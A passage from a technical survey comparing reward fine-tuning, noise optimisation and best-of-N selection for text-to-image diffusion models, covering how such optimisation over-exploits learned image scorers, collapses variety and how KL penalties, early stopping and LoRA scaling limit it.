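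Increasing the penalty can have much the same effect as stopping earlier. When the MIRA researchers increased $\beta$ in their darkness experiments, the target score fell and the CLIP score rose. They note that stopping early would also trade a lower target score for a higher CLIP score. To show that a penalty is worth its extra computation, researchers would need to compare it with early stopping at the same target score, as Tang and colleagues did with their black rabbits and white chickens.

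ReNO's other precaution is to optimise four scorers together. If one scorer overrates an image and the others don't, its error has less influence on the total. In Eyring and colleagues' comparison with DOODL, which used the first 50 prompts in each category of a benchmark, optimising SD-Turbo's noise for CLIPScore alone raised CLIPScore from 0.362 to 0.483 and the benchmark's colour score from 60.4 to 70.1. With all four scorers, CLIPScore rose only to 0.437, but the colour score reached 82.1. The colour score isn't fully independent of the scorers, though, because it and ImageReward, one of the four, both build on BLIP.

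However, a weighted sum can rise even when one of the scores falls. With ReNO's weights, a rise of 0.1 in ImageReward would offset a two-point fall in PickScore, which is a fifth of PickScore's usual range. A stricter rule would reject any image on which any score had fallen.

Mixing scorers also doesn't reduce the errors they share. Averaging four scorers with independent errors of the same size halves the typical error, but if all four overrate the same thing, the average overrates it just as much.

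## Fine-tuning the generator on the same scorers

Gradient guidance and noise optimisation repeat their work for every image. Reward fine-tuning instead changes the generator's weights $\theta$ once, so that its ordinary images score higher. The usual objective is the average score over prompts $c$ and random noise $z$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z}\big[\,r(G_\theta(z, c),\, c)\,\big]$$

Noise optimisation searches for a good $z$ with $\theta$ fixed, whereas fine-tuning leaves $z$ random and searches for weights $\theta$ that raise the score across all prompts and seeds. $J$ does not reward variety or resemblance to the original generator, so only other parts of the training can protect them.

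### Sending the scorer's gradient into the weights

Xu and colleagues introduced Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) alongside ImageReward. They scored the denoised estimates during 40-step generations. For the first 15 steps every estimate scored low, and only after about step 30 did the scores show which images would turn out well. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random step between 30 and 40, jumps from there to the denoised estimate, and backpropagates its score through that single pass. Training minimises

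$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(r(\hat{x}_0, c))\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ turns a high score into a low loss. The second term is the ordinary diffusion loss on captioned pictures, and it pulls the generator back towards the kind of data it first learned from.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, score the finished image instead. Their method, DRaFT, can backpropagate through all 50 sampling steps or only the last $K$. The table shows average HPS v2 scores after they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on that scorer.

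| Backpropagation through | HPS v2 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| All 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last step only | 0.347 |
| Last step, with extra noise samples (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

Backpropagating through every sampling step does worst because the gradient explodes over long chains. DRaFT-LV gets a lower-variance gradient from the last step by repeatedly adding a little noise to the finished image and denoising it again.

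Xu and colleagues had found training through the last step alone very unstable, with bad results. One possible reason for the difference is that Clark and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ of a layer and trains only a small addition to it:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so they contain few numbers, and their product starts at zero. DRaFT also applies weight decay, which keeps shrinking these matrices and so gently pulls the generator towards its original weights.

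*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents AlignProp, which also uses LoRA and so trains about 800,000 weights instead of 800 million. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. In the paper's tests, this gave an HPS v2 score of 0.330, compared with 0.314 when backpropagating through only the last ten steps and 0.291 through only the last one. These results contradict DRaFT's, although both teams tuned early versions of Stable Diffusion on the same scorer. Training settings may explain the difference, since Clark and colleagues found that limiting the size of the gradient greatly improved full backpropagation.

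AlignProp's objective has no term that keeps the generator close to the original model, but its images still improved. With HPS v2 as the target, people preferred its images to those of untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 79% of comparisons on quality and 66% on prompt match.

### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning methods need the scorer's output but not its gradient, so they also work with an object counter or a file size. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action. With a stochastic sampler, each step has a probability under the current weights. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, give the basic gradient as

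$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0, c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

In practice, training compares each image's score with an average, then makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely.

Reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO need many more images than gradient methods such as AlignProp. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison, AlignProp reached an HPS v2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. The DDPO paper relied on early stopping to limit over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest scaled reinforcement learning from at most 398 prompts to 1.5 million and, as in ReFL, added the ordinary diffusion loss.

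Group-relative methods took over in 2025. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted one from language models to flow-matching generators. It generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Flow generators normally sample deterministically, so Liu and colleagues replaced the sampler with a stochastic one that keeps the same distribution at every noise level. For each image and step, training then maximises

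$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator. Each step is Gaussian, so the KL term is the squared difference between the two generators' velocity predictions, multiplied by a constant for that noise level.

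Clipping limits how far one batch of images can move the weights, but not how far they drift over many batches. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if every image comes from the current weights, $\rho$ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Only the KL term penalises drift from the original generator. *OP-GRPO* (2026), which reuses older images to save computation, builds on the same KL-penalised objective. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) says the penalty discourages both reward hacking and the loss of earlier abilities.

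Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences within a group. PickScores of 20, 21 and 22 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 21.00, 21.01 and 21.02. If tuning makes the images in a group more alike, tiny differences that may be only scorer error count as much as large ones.

### Collapse

The best-known early failure comes from DRaFT, in which Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but later the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image again and again. The predictor never receives the prompt, so the same image can score highest for every animal.

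When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through every denoising step, the generator was making the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore varies the number of steps it backpropagates through.

A generator with only two weights shows how this happens. Let its output be $x = m + sz$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and start from $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. Suppose the score peaks at 6, with $r(x) = -(x-6)^2/2$. The average score is then

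$$J = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big((m-6)^2 + s^2\big)$$

The gradient is $6 - m$ for the mean and $-s$ for the spread. Training moves the mean to 6 and shrinks the spread to zero, so every noise sample gives the same output. A single peak in the scorer is enough to cause this, even if the scorer has no errors.

Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety in two ways. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the generator collapsed even when they switched off 95%. They also rewarded differences between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

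Newer generators collapse too, though less completely. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without the KL penalty, its images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical images for the same prompt. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that the reinforcement learning methods they compared often settled on a few high-scoring patterns with similar backgrounds and layouts.

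### Too much detail

In a longer training run, Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor, using the much broader HPD v2 prompts. The tuned generator produced more detailed and stylised images, and some matched their prompts better. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the original generator managed less than half the time. But it also drew rich detail even when a prompt asked for a simple drawing. Combining three scorers didn't prevent this, perhaps because all three tend to overrate detail.

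A learned style can spread beyond the training prompts. Clark and colleagues tuned a model on HPS v2 with only the 45 animal prompts, and it applied its new style to other subjects. They present this as successful generalisation, which it is if users want the style, but an unwanted style would presumably spread in the same way.

The Pinterest team saw a related problem when they tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. They reimplemented the competing methods and asked people to compare images for 400 prompts. The scores in the table are for prompts from real users.

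| | ImageReward (target) | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.17 | 5.78 | – |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.44 | 5.82 | 2 |
| Pinterest's reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 |

The fifth-place method diverged during training. ReFL had by far the highest target score, but people ranked it below reward-weighted training, which gives high-scoring images more weight in the ordinary training loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute ReFL's score to reward hacking. In their examples, ReFL and DRaFT produce too much detail and high-frequency noise (fine speckle that doesn't belong to any object).

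Gradient methods may be prone to surface flaws because most of them backpropagate only through late steps, which determine fine detail. Shen and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the target. They trained one model on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on the cleanest quarter, and one on the whole process. Annotators compared the three models' images for 200 prompts and, if any image was oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail, marked the worst one as hacked. Training only on the cleanest quarter led to many more hacked images.

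That can't be the whole explanation, since the same weights act at every step. Clark and colleagues found that weights trained through only the last step had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the image changed much.

### Is reinforcement learning safer?

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as less prone to over-optimisation but less efficient. This may be because a method that raises the score slowly has less opportunity to exploit it. In AlignProp's tests, for instance, DDPO raised HPS v2 only from 0.286 to 0.293 on unseen prompts, while AlignProp reached 0.332. People also preferred AlignProp's images on quality, by 82% to 18%.

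It is fairer to compare methods at the same target score. Pinterest's method and DRaFT reached nearly the same ImageReward score, and people preferred Pinterest's images. Shen and colleagues' results on FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator, show no such advantage for reinforcement learning. With HPS v2.1 as the target, the group-relative method DanceGRPO finished within 0.002 points of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. All three got fewer excellent ratings than the untuned generator, and DRaFT-LV, at 4.7%, lost the least. DanceGRPO's images also had surface flaws, such as excessive gloss and bright outlines. These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent the problem on newer generators, though Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV and were promoting a competing method.

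### KL penalties and early stopping

Flow-GRPO provides the clearest test of a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty, on targets that included the GenEval benchmark and PickScore. The last three columns use a separate set of prompts. DeQA is a network that rates image quality.

| Target | KL penalty | Target score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
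|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

GenEval started at 0.63 and PickScore at 21.72, so the penalty reduced the final target scores little or not at all. With GenEval as the target, it also prevented a large loss of quality. With PickScore as the target, the held-out scores were good with or without the penalty, even though the generator trained without it had collapsed to one style. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the evaluation metrics. These metrics also score one image at a time, so they can't detect that fifty seeds give the same picture.

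Flow-GRPO's KL penalty protects variety well because it compares the original and tuned generators at every step from the same noisy array. Together, these comparisons give the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between finished images. A penalty on finished images alone would be less strict, since a generator can drop most of its pictures while raising that divergence only a little, as the earlier calculation showed. Fine-tuning also can't change the initial noise. If the original generator would turn a particular noise array into a watercolour and the tuned one turns it into a glossy illustration, that difference adds to the penalty, even if glossy illustrations were already common.

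Early stopping is simpler, but Liu and colleagues found that it isn't equivalent. With a suitable KL penalty and longer training, they matched the high target score of the unpenalised run while preserving image quality. The two-weight generator shows one way the two can differ. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best weights are

$$m = \frac{6}{1+\beta}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

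With early stopping and small gradient steps, the spread $s$ falls as the mean $m$ rises, following $s = 1 - m/6$. The table compares the spread at the same mean.

| Mean output | Spread with early stopping | Spread with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The penalty keeps more variety for the same shift in the average, but if 6 is a bad output, both methods still move towards it. Liu and colleagues report that reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts and that the penalty slowed training.

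### Scaling down the LoRA weights

LoRA allows a correction after training. Since the fine-tuning is a separate addition to each layer, a user can multiply it by a number $\alpha$ below 1:

$$h = W_0 x + \alpha BAx$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original generator, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully tuned one. Clark and colleagues found that the images change smoothly in between. They used $\alpha = 0.75$ for the samples from their three-scorer model.

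They also compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty, training on HPS v2 and using PickScore as the held-out scorer. LoRA scaling kept PickScore highest for a given HPS v2 score. It also requires only one training run to cover every LoRA strength, while each new KL weight requires another run.

This doesn't contradict the Flow-GRPO result. Clark and colleagues computed their KL penalty only at the last denoising step, where it can do little to preserve layout or subject, while Flow-GRPO applies its penalty throughout denoising. Clark and colleagues also measured agreement between two scorers built on the same kind of CLIP network, rather than variety. In the two-weight example, scaling down a fully collapsed generator gives the same means and spreads as early stopping, so the example is no reason to expect LoRA scaling to do better.

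### Changing what the score rewards

Another approach is to correct the score before training on it. Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, scores each image twice with a CLIP-based scorer. It adds words for a wanted quality, such as realism, to one copy of the prompt, and words for an unwanted quality to the other. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the embeddings of the two texts, the relative score is

$$r_1 - r_2 = E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2)$$

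A bias that raises both scores equally, such as a bonus for reddish pictures, cancels out, but a bias that depends on the added words remains. If the scorer associates "realistic" with a particular kind of lighting, training will push the generator towards that lighting.

SRPO produced the rise in excellent ratings described earlier, from 5.3% to 29.4%. The relative score seems to account for nearly all of the rise, because the same underlying training method reached only 3.9% with the plain HPS v2.1 score. SRPO had an advantage because it was aimed at realism, one of the qualities people rated. Its results also depend on how well the scorer's training data covers a style. For "Cyberpunk", which is rare in that data, SRPO produced grid-like artifacts.

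A relative score still judges one image at a time. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest also scored whole batches. In one experiment a classifier sorted generated people by skin tone, and the score for the batch was

$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a}\Big(\text{share}_a - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. An even mix scores 0, while a batch entirely from one of four groups scores −0.87. They report that training on this together with ImageReward and an object detector improved diversity as well as human preference. A score like this could counter the shift towards White faces that the audit of ReNO found, but it protects only the attributes that developers choose to measure.

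### Different goals for different steps

Most reinforcement learning methods give every denoising step of an image the same final score. Yan and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, because early steps have little clear connection with the score and late steps can only adjust detail. Their method, SGPO (August 2026), divides generation into three stages based on the noise level and changes in prompt match. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise. In the middle stage, it uses the target score, plus a bonus for exploration when prompt match is improving. It rewards late steps for staying close to what the original generator would have produced for the prompt.

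To compare the methods fairly, Yan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each one until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0. DPOK is a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty. TDPO, from *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, estimates a separate reward for each step. LPIPS measures variety here, so higher is better, while a lower FID is better.

| | Aesthetic (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS |
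|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.92 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.90 | 95 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.79 | 63 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.68 | 101 | 0.517 |
| DDPO with SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 1.00 | 49 | 0.653 |

SGPO is the only method in the table that improved both held-out scores, and it kept the images varied. DPOK's images had a better FID and more variety than DDPO's, as expected with a KL penalty, but a lower ImageReward. TDPO did badly on most measures, although in the paper that introduced it, it generalised to held-out scorers better than its rivals did. The results in this table also come from a team testing its own method against others', so they need the same caution.

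The late-stage reward seems to contribute little. In a separate experiment with PickScore as the target, removing the late-stage reward lowered the CLIP score from 0.244 to 0.241 and slightly reduced a measure of diversity. Most of the improvement came from the middle stage.

A rise of half a point in aesthetic score is also mild optimisation. When Yan and colleagues trained further, SGPO held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7, and then the other measures began to worsen. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, with PickScore as the target, SGPO did better than Flow-GRPO on all five reported measures and kept prompt match and diversity close to those of the untuned generators.

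## How the two kinds of exploitation compare

Steering and fine-tuning use the same scorers, so they are subject to the same biases. Both produce oversaturated colour, for example. They differ in what they can change and in how many images a mistake affects.

| | Guidance and noise optimisation | Reward fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The steps or noise of one image | Weights that all images share |
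| What an error affects | That image | All later images, including those for new prompts |
| Nearly the same image from every seed | Happens if separate runs end in the same place | Common after long training without a penalty |
| How to undo the damage | Go back to the original noise, or steer less | Remove or scale down the added weights |
| Extra computation | For every image | Once, during training |

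### Which images each method can reach

Freezing the generator only weakly limits what noise optimisation can produce. DOODL's editing experiments ran a sampler backwards from real photographs to find noise that reproduces them. A frozen generator can therefore produce a very wide range of pictures, including many that it would almost never make from random noise.

Noise optimisation also has a lot of freedom for each image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, DNO adjusts about 836,000 numbers to improve one picture. AlignProp trains about 800,000 weights, and every prompt and seed has to share them. The count is only a rough guide, because a weight and a noise value do different things, but the sharing matters. Suppose the scorer's gradient for image $i$ is $g_i = \bar{g} + h_i$, where $\bar{g}$ is the average over all images and the $h_i$ average to zero. If every image must change in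 the same way, a small change of size $\ell$ can raise the average score by at most $\ell\,\lVert\bar{g}\rVert$, because the $h_i$ cancel out. If each image can change in its own way, the average gain is

$$\ell\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{g} + h_i \rVert \;\ge\; \ell\,\lVert \bar{g} \rVert$$

A real generator can respond differently to different prompts, so fine-tuning lies between these two cases. Fine-tuning should mostly exploit errors that recur across many images, such as a preference for rich detail. Noise optimisation can also exploit a scorer's error on a single image.

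An experiment by Clark and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned a generator so that an image classifier would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures. The classifier relies heavily on texture, so the fine-tuning exploited a weakness that applies to more or less any animal.

### How far an error spreads

Fine-tuning on one set of prompts also changes the images a model generates for other prompts. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2 using prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then tested it on prompts from HPD v2. The score rose from 0.270 to 0.335, more than three-quarters of the gain from tuning on HPD v2's own training prompts, which raised it to 0.354. Much less carried over between scorers, since tuning on PickScore raised the HPS v2 score only to 0.287.

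Steering doesn't change the generator, so each new image starts afresh, but the same error can still recur. In the audit of pictures of people, every ReNO run started from the unmodified generator, and optimising for HPS v2 still made 95% of the people White. Someone who steers every image with the same scorer gets that scorer's bias in every image, much as if they had fine-tuned the generator on it.

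### Collapse without any training

Separate noise-optimisation runs can also collapse. Take the earlier example in which outputs start as $N(0,1)$ and the score peaks at 6, and let the generator simply output its noise. Each step moves an output $x$ to $x + \ell(6 - x)$. After $k$ steps, the outputs have mean $m$ and spread $s$, where

$$m = 6\,(1-q), \qquad s = q, \qquad q = (1-\ell)^k$$

This gives $s = 1 - m/6$, the same relation as for fine-tuning with early stopping. With $\ell = 0.1$, the spread after 50 steps is about 0.005, so every seed gives nearly the same output even though no weights have changed.

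Real scorers don't have one simple peak, and real runs usually end near their own starting points. ReNO's images were more varied than unoptimised ones by general measures, though in the audit they lost most of their racial variety. Steering seems less likely to collapse to the same picture for every prompt, because each run starts from an ordinary picture for its own prompt and the frozen generator still responds to that prompt at every step.

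### Repair and cost

A user who dislikes a steered image can return to the original noise and get the original image back. Fine-tuning is almost as easy to undo if the developer used LoRA and kept the LoRA weights separate from the model. It is harder to undo if they merged those weights into the model and released only the merged version.

LoRA also makes some adjustments easier than steering does. Clark and colleagues added LoRA weights trained on PickScore to weights trained on HPS v2 in different proportions, which gave a smooth range of styles without more training, although the pictures were more saturated and detailed than the original generator's. A noise optimiser would need a new search for every image at every proportion.

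Whether fine-tuning or steering takes less computing time depends on the number of images. Tang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning with AlignProp needs about 12 hours on one A800 graphics processor, while steering with DNO takes up to five minutes per image on the same hardware. At five minutes per image, AlignProp takes less time overall after about 144 images, and DDPO, a fine-tuning method that needs about 56 hours, does so after about 670. DNO needs less memory, under 15 GB, while the fine-tuning methods typically use four to eight large processors. Steering makes sense for an artist who wants a dozen good pictures or keeps changing the scorer, but it is hard to justify for a public image service.

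### Is steering less prone to reward hacking?

Researchers often present inference-time methods as the safer choice. The ReNO paper argues that a frozen generator with typical noise should not show reward hacking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that fine-tuning may reduce diversity through collapse.

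There is some support for this view. Steering runs are short, start from an ordinary picture of the right subject, and spoil only one image if they go wrong. People also clearly preferred ReNO's images to unoptimised ones, whereas ReFL and DanceGRPO lowered the share of excellent images when Shen and colleagues used them to tune FLUX.1-dev.

But much of this safety comes from stopping early, and fine-tuning can be stopped early too. An optimiser that keeps going can raise the score about as far by changing the noise as by changing the weights. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 8.59 in five minutes, compared with 8.94 for AlignProp and 7.18 for DDPO. With HPS v2 as the target, DNO reached 0.324, AlignProp 0.330 and DDPO 0.287. Tang and colleagues consider this a success because DNO matches the best fine-tuning methods without changing the generator. It also means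 that DNO can be used to exploit the scorer to a similar degree. They did not compare the quality of the steered and tuned images, so we can't tell from these results which method exploited the scorer more.

A comparison by Clark and colleagues also shows only which method raised the score further, not which made better pictures. On the HPD v2 test prompts, their fine-tuned generator achieved a higher HPS v2 score than both DOODL and the best of 16 ordinary images. They gave DOODL only 20 optimisation steps, but even that made generation about 60 times slower than normal.

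### Contests on quality

*MIRA* compares steered and tuned images more directly. GPT-4o judged MIRA's noise-optimised images against those from three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one fine-tuned with DDPO and the others with Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, which learn from pairs of preferred and rejected images.

The table gives the results for 45 animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor as the target. The last column shows how often the judge preferred each method's images to those from the unmodified generator.

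| | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | MIRA preferred to it | Preferred to unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.9 | 60% | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.3 | 62% | 49% |
| D3PO | 6.03 | 23.3 | 73% | 53% |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 62% | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 80% | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | – | 60% |

MIRA beat all three tuned generators. It also won on prompts with two animals (58%, 67% and 64%, in the same order) and on prompts with an animal and an object (55%, 63% and 68%). This seems to support the idea that steering is safer.

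However, DNO is also a steering method, and in comparisons with the unmodified generator it did worse than any of the tuned models. It also had the lowest prompt match. The same table therefore supports both sides of the argument. The simplest explanation is that DNO pushed the score much further than the other methods did, and that the amount of optimisation mattered more than whether it acted on noise or weights.

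The study compared image quality without first matching the methods' target scores. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO had both raised the aesthetic score at least about twice as much as MIRA, so MIRA may have won partly by changing its images less. The scores for MIRA and DDPO happened to be almost equal, at 5.65 and 5.62. MIRA won that comparison 60% to 40%, with a standard error of 5 points, which is suggestive but not decisive.

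DDPO may also have been a weak baseline. It scored 5.62 after 12 hours of training, while Tang and colleagues list 7.18 after 56 hours, and Clark and colleagues report 7.4 from results that DDPO's developers sent them. The judge's instructions discouraged oversaturated and oversharpened pictures and asked for soft, diffused lighting. These instructions probably helped MIRA as well, since they penalise the usual look of images optimised for beauty.

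The brightness experiments are stronger evidence for MIRA because it beat DDPO on both the target score and the judge's preference, so the methods don't need to be compared at matched scores. MIRA reached a brightness of 0.81 against DDPO's 0.57, and the judge preferred its images 73% of the time. With darkness as the target, MIRA scored 0.89 against DDPO's 0.78, and the judge preferred its images 83% of the time. Still, average pixel brightness is a much simpler target than a preference scorer.

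None of these studies was designed to compare steered and tuned images at the same target score, so the claim that steering is less prone to reward hacking remains mostly untested. Tang and colleagues matched scores in one experiment, but only to compare DNO with and without its regulariser. A proper test would use one generator and one scorer, stop each method at the same several scores, and have people judge both the individual images and the variety across seeds.

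### Selection as a yardstick

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a useful reference point because there is an exact limit on how far it can move the distribution. Rank each image by $u$, the share of ordinary images for the same prompt that score lower. For ordinary images, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, it has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is never greater than $N$. Selection can therefore make an image at most $N$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the generator's distribution is

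$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ties between scores make the KL divergence smaller. For $N = 50$ the limit is about 2.9 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). This limit depends only on $N$, so it holds for any scorer, however bad.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 50 lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Neither noise optimisation nor fine-tuning has a built-in limit like this, although a KL penalty can provide one for fine-tuning. In Tang and colleagues' tests of DNO, a noise optimisation method, aesthetic scores were about eight standard deviations above the average. Moving the average of a normal distribution that far takes a KL divergence of at least $8^2/2 = 32$ nats.

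This yardstick also suggests that MIRA optimised the aesthetic predictor very little. The *MIRA* paper reports an average score of 5.37 for single images, and 6.04, 6.08 and 6.11 for the best of 30, 40 and 50 images. These averages fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33 almost perfectly. Under that distribution, the best of three images would score 5.65 on average, the same as MIRA. Generating three images takes about seven seconds, while MIRA took five minutes.

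MIRA may still improve things that the aesthetic score does not measure, since the judge preferred its images to the best of 50. But when the researchers gave both methods the same amount of time, MIRA's lead nearly disappeared. They ran similar contests against three methods that select among half-finished images:

| MIRA against | Aesthetic | Darkness | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 53% | 80% | 82% |
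| CoDe, 20 candidates | 56% | 73% | 78% |
| FK Steering, 16 particles | 58% | 76% | 73% |
| DAS, 8 particles | 38% | 78% | 80% |

FK Steering and DAS are sequential Monte Carlo methods. They generate several images, called particles, in parallel. At intervals they estimate how well each unfinished image will score, copy the promising ones and drop the others.

MIRA won 17 of 45 comparisons against DAS on the aesthetic target. With so few prompts, none of the four aesthetic results is clearly different from an even split. They give no evidence that optimising the noise with gradients produces better-looking pictures than selection does in the same time.

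Selection works less well for brightness and darkness because the generator rarely makes very bright or very dark pictures. Picking the best of 50 raised the brightness score only from −0.12 to 0.11, while MIRA reached 0.81 in its full run. Selection is safe because it can only choose from pictures the generator has already made, but this also makes it useless when none of them is close to what the user wants.

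### Selecting more than once

Selecting among half-finished images relaxes the limit. Suppose a method picks the best of $K$ partial images at each of $M$ points during generation. Each choice can make a partial image up to $K$ times as likely, so a finished image can become up to $K^M$ times as likely. The KL divergence can reach

$$M\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

With 20 candidates and five selection points, this is 10.2 nats, compared with 2.0 for choosing once among 20 finished images, which takes the same amount of denoising. The difference helps explain how *CoDe*'s compression experiment could produce unnatural images without gradients. Sequential Monte Carlo is usually less greedy, because it copies partial images with probabilities that depend on their scores instead of always keeping the best, and it is designed to sample from the tilted distribution.

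Wang and colleagues try to make this kind of steering more efficient. In ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, the score is used only after the generator has taken its steps, so most particles may already have moved towards low-scoring images. Their method, TRI-TSMC, generates a group of images and then trains a small network to adjust the denoising steps towards paths like those that led to high scores. The method limits how far each round of training can move the distribution.

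The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the target. In the table, GenEval and HPS are held-out measures. TRI-TSMC works with four images at a time but generates eight in total.

| | ImageReward (target) | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.256 |
| Best of 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.267 |
| FK Steering, 4 particles | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.261 |
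| Best of 8 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.276 |
| FK Steering, 8 particles | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.270 |
| TRI-TSMC | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.270 |

TRI-TSMC has the highest target score, but best-of-8 sampling does better on both held-out measures, with a large gap on GenEval (0.67 to 0.60). Wang and colleagues explain the lower HPS score by noting that their method optimises ImageReward instead. TRI-TSMC still scores well above unsteered images on both held-out measures, so this is hardly severe reward hacking. But its gain in target score over best-of-8 brought no detectable benefit on either measure. FK Steering did slightly worse than best-of-$N$ on all three measures at both sizes, perhaps because copying partial images leaves fewer distinct candidates at the end.

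The fine-tuned generator, Diffusion-DPO, did much worse than best-of-4 sampling. The comparison is uneven, because Diffusion-DPO was not tuned on ImageReward and makes only one image instead of four. But it shows how much a user can gain from a few extra tries without changing the generator or its sampling steps.

### Training a network to optimise the noise

A noise hypernetwork falls between steering and fine-tuning. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, in *Noise Hypernetworks*, a 2025 paper by some of ReNO's developers, train a network $f$ that takes random noise $z$ and the prompt and returns a change to the noise. The frozen one-step generator $G$ then makes an image from $z + f(z)$. Training minimises

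$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 - r\big(G(z + f(z))\big)\Big]$$

The network is a copy of the generator with LoRA weights. It initially outputs zero, so training begins from the generator's ordinary images. Eyring and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts and the same four scorers as ReNO.

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the changed noise and ordinary Gaussian noise. The exact divergence is

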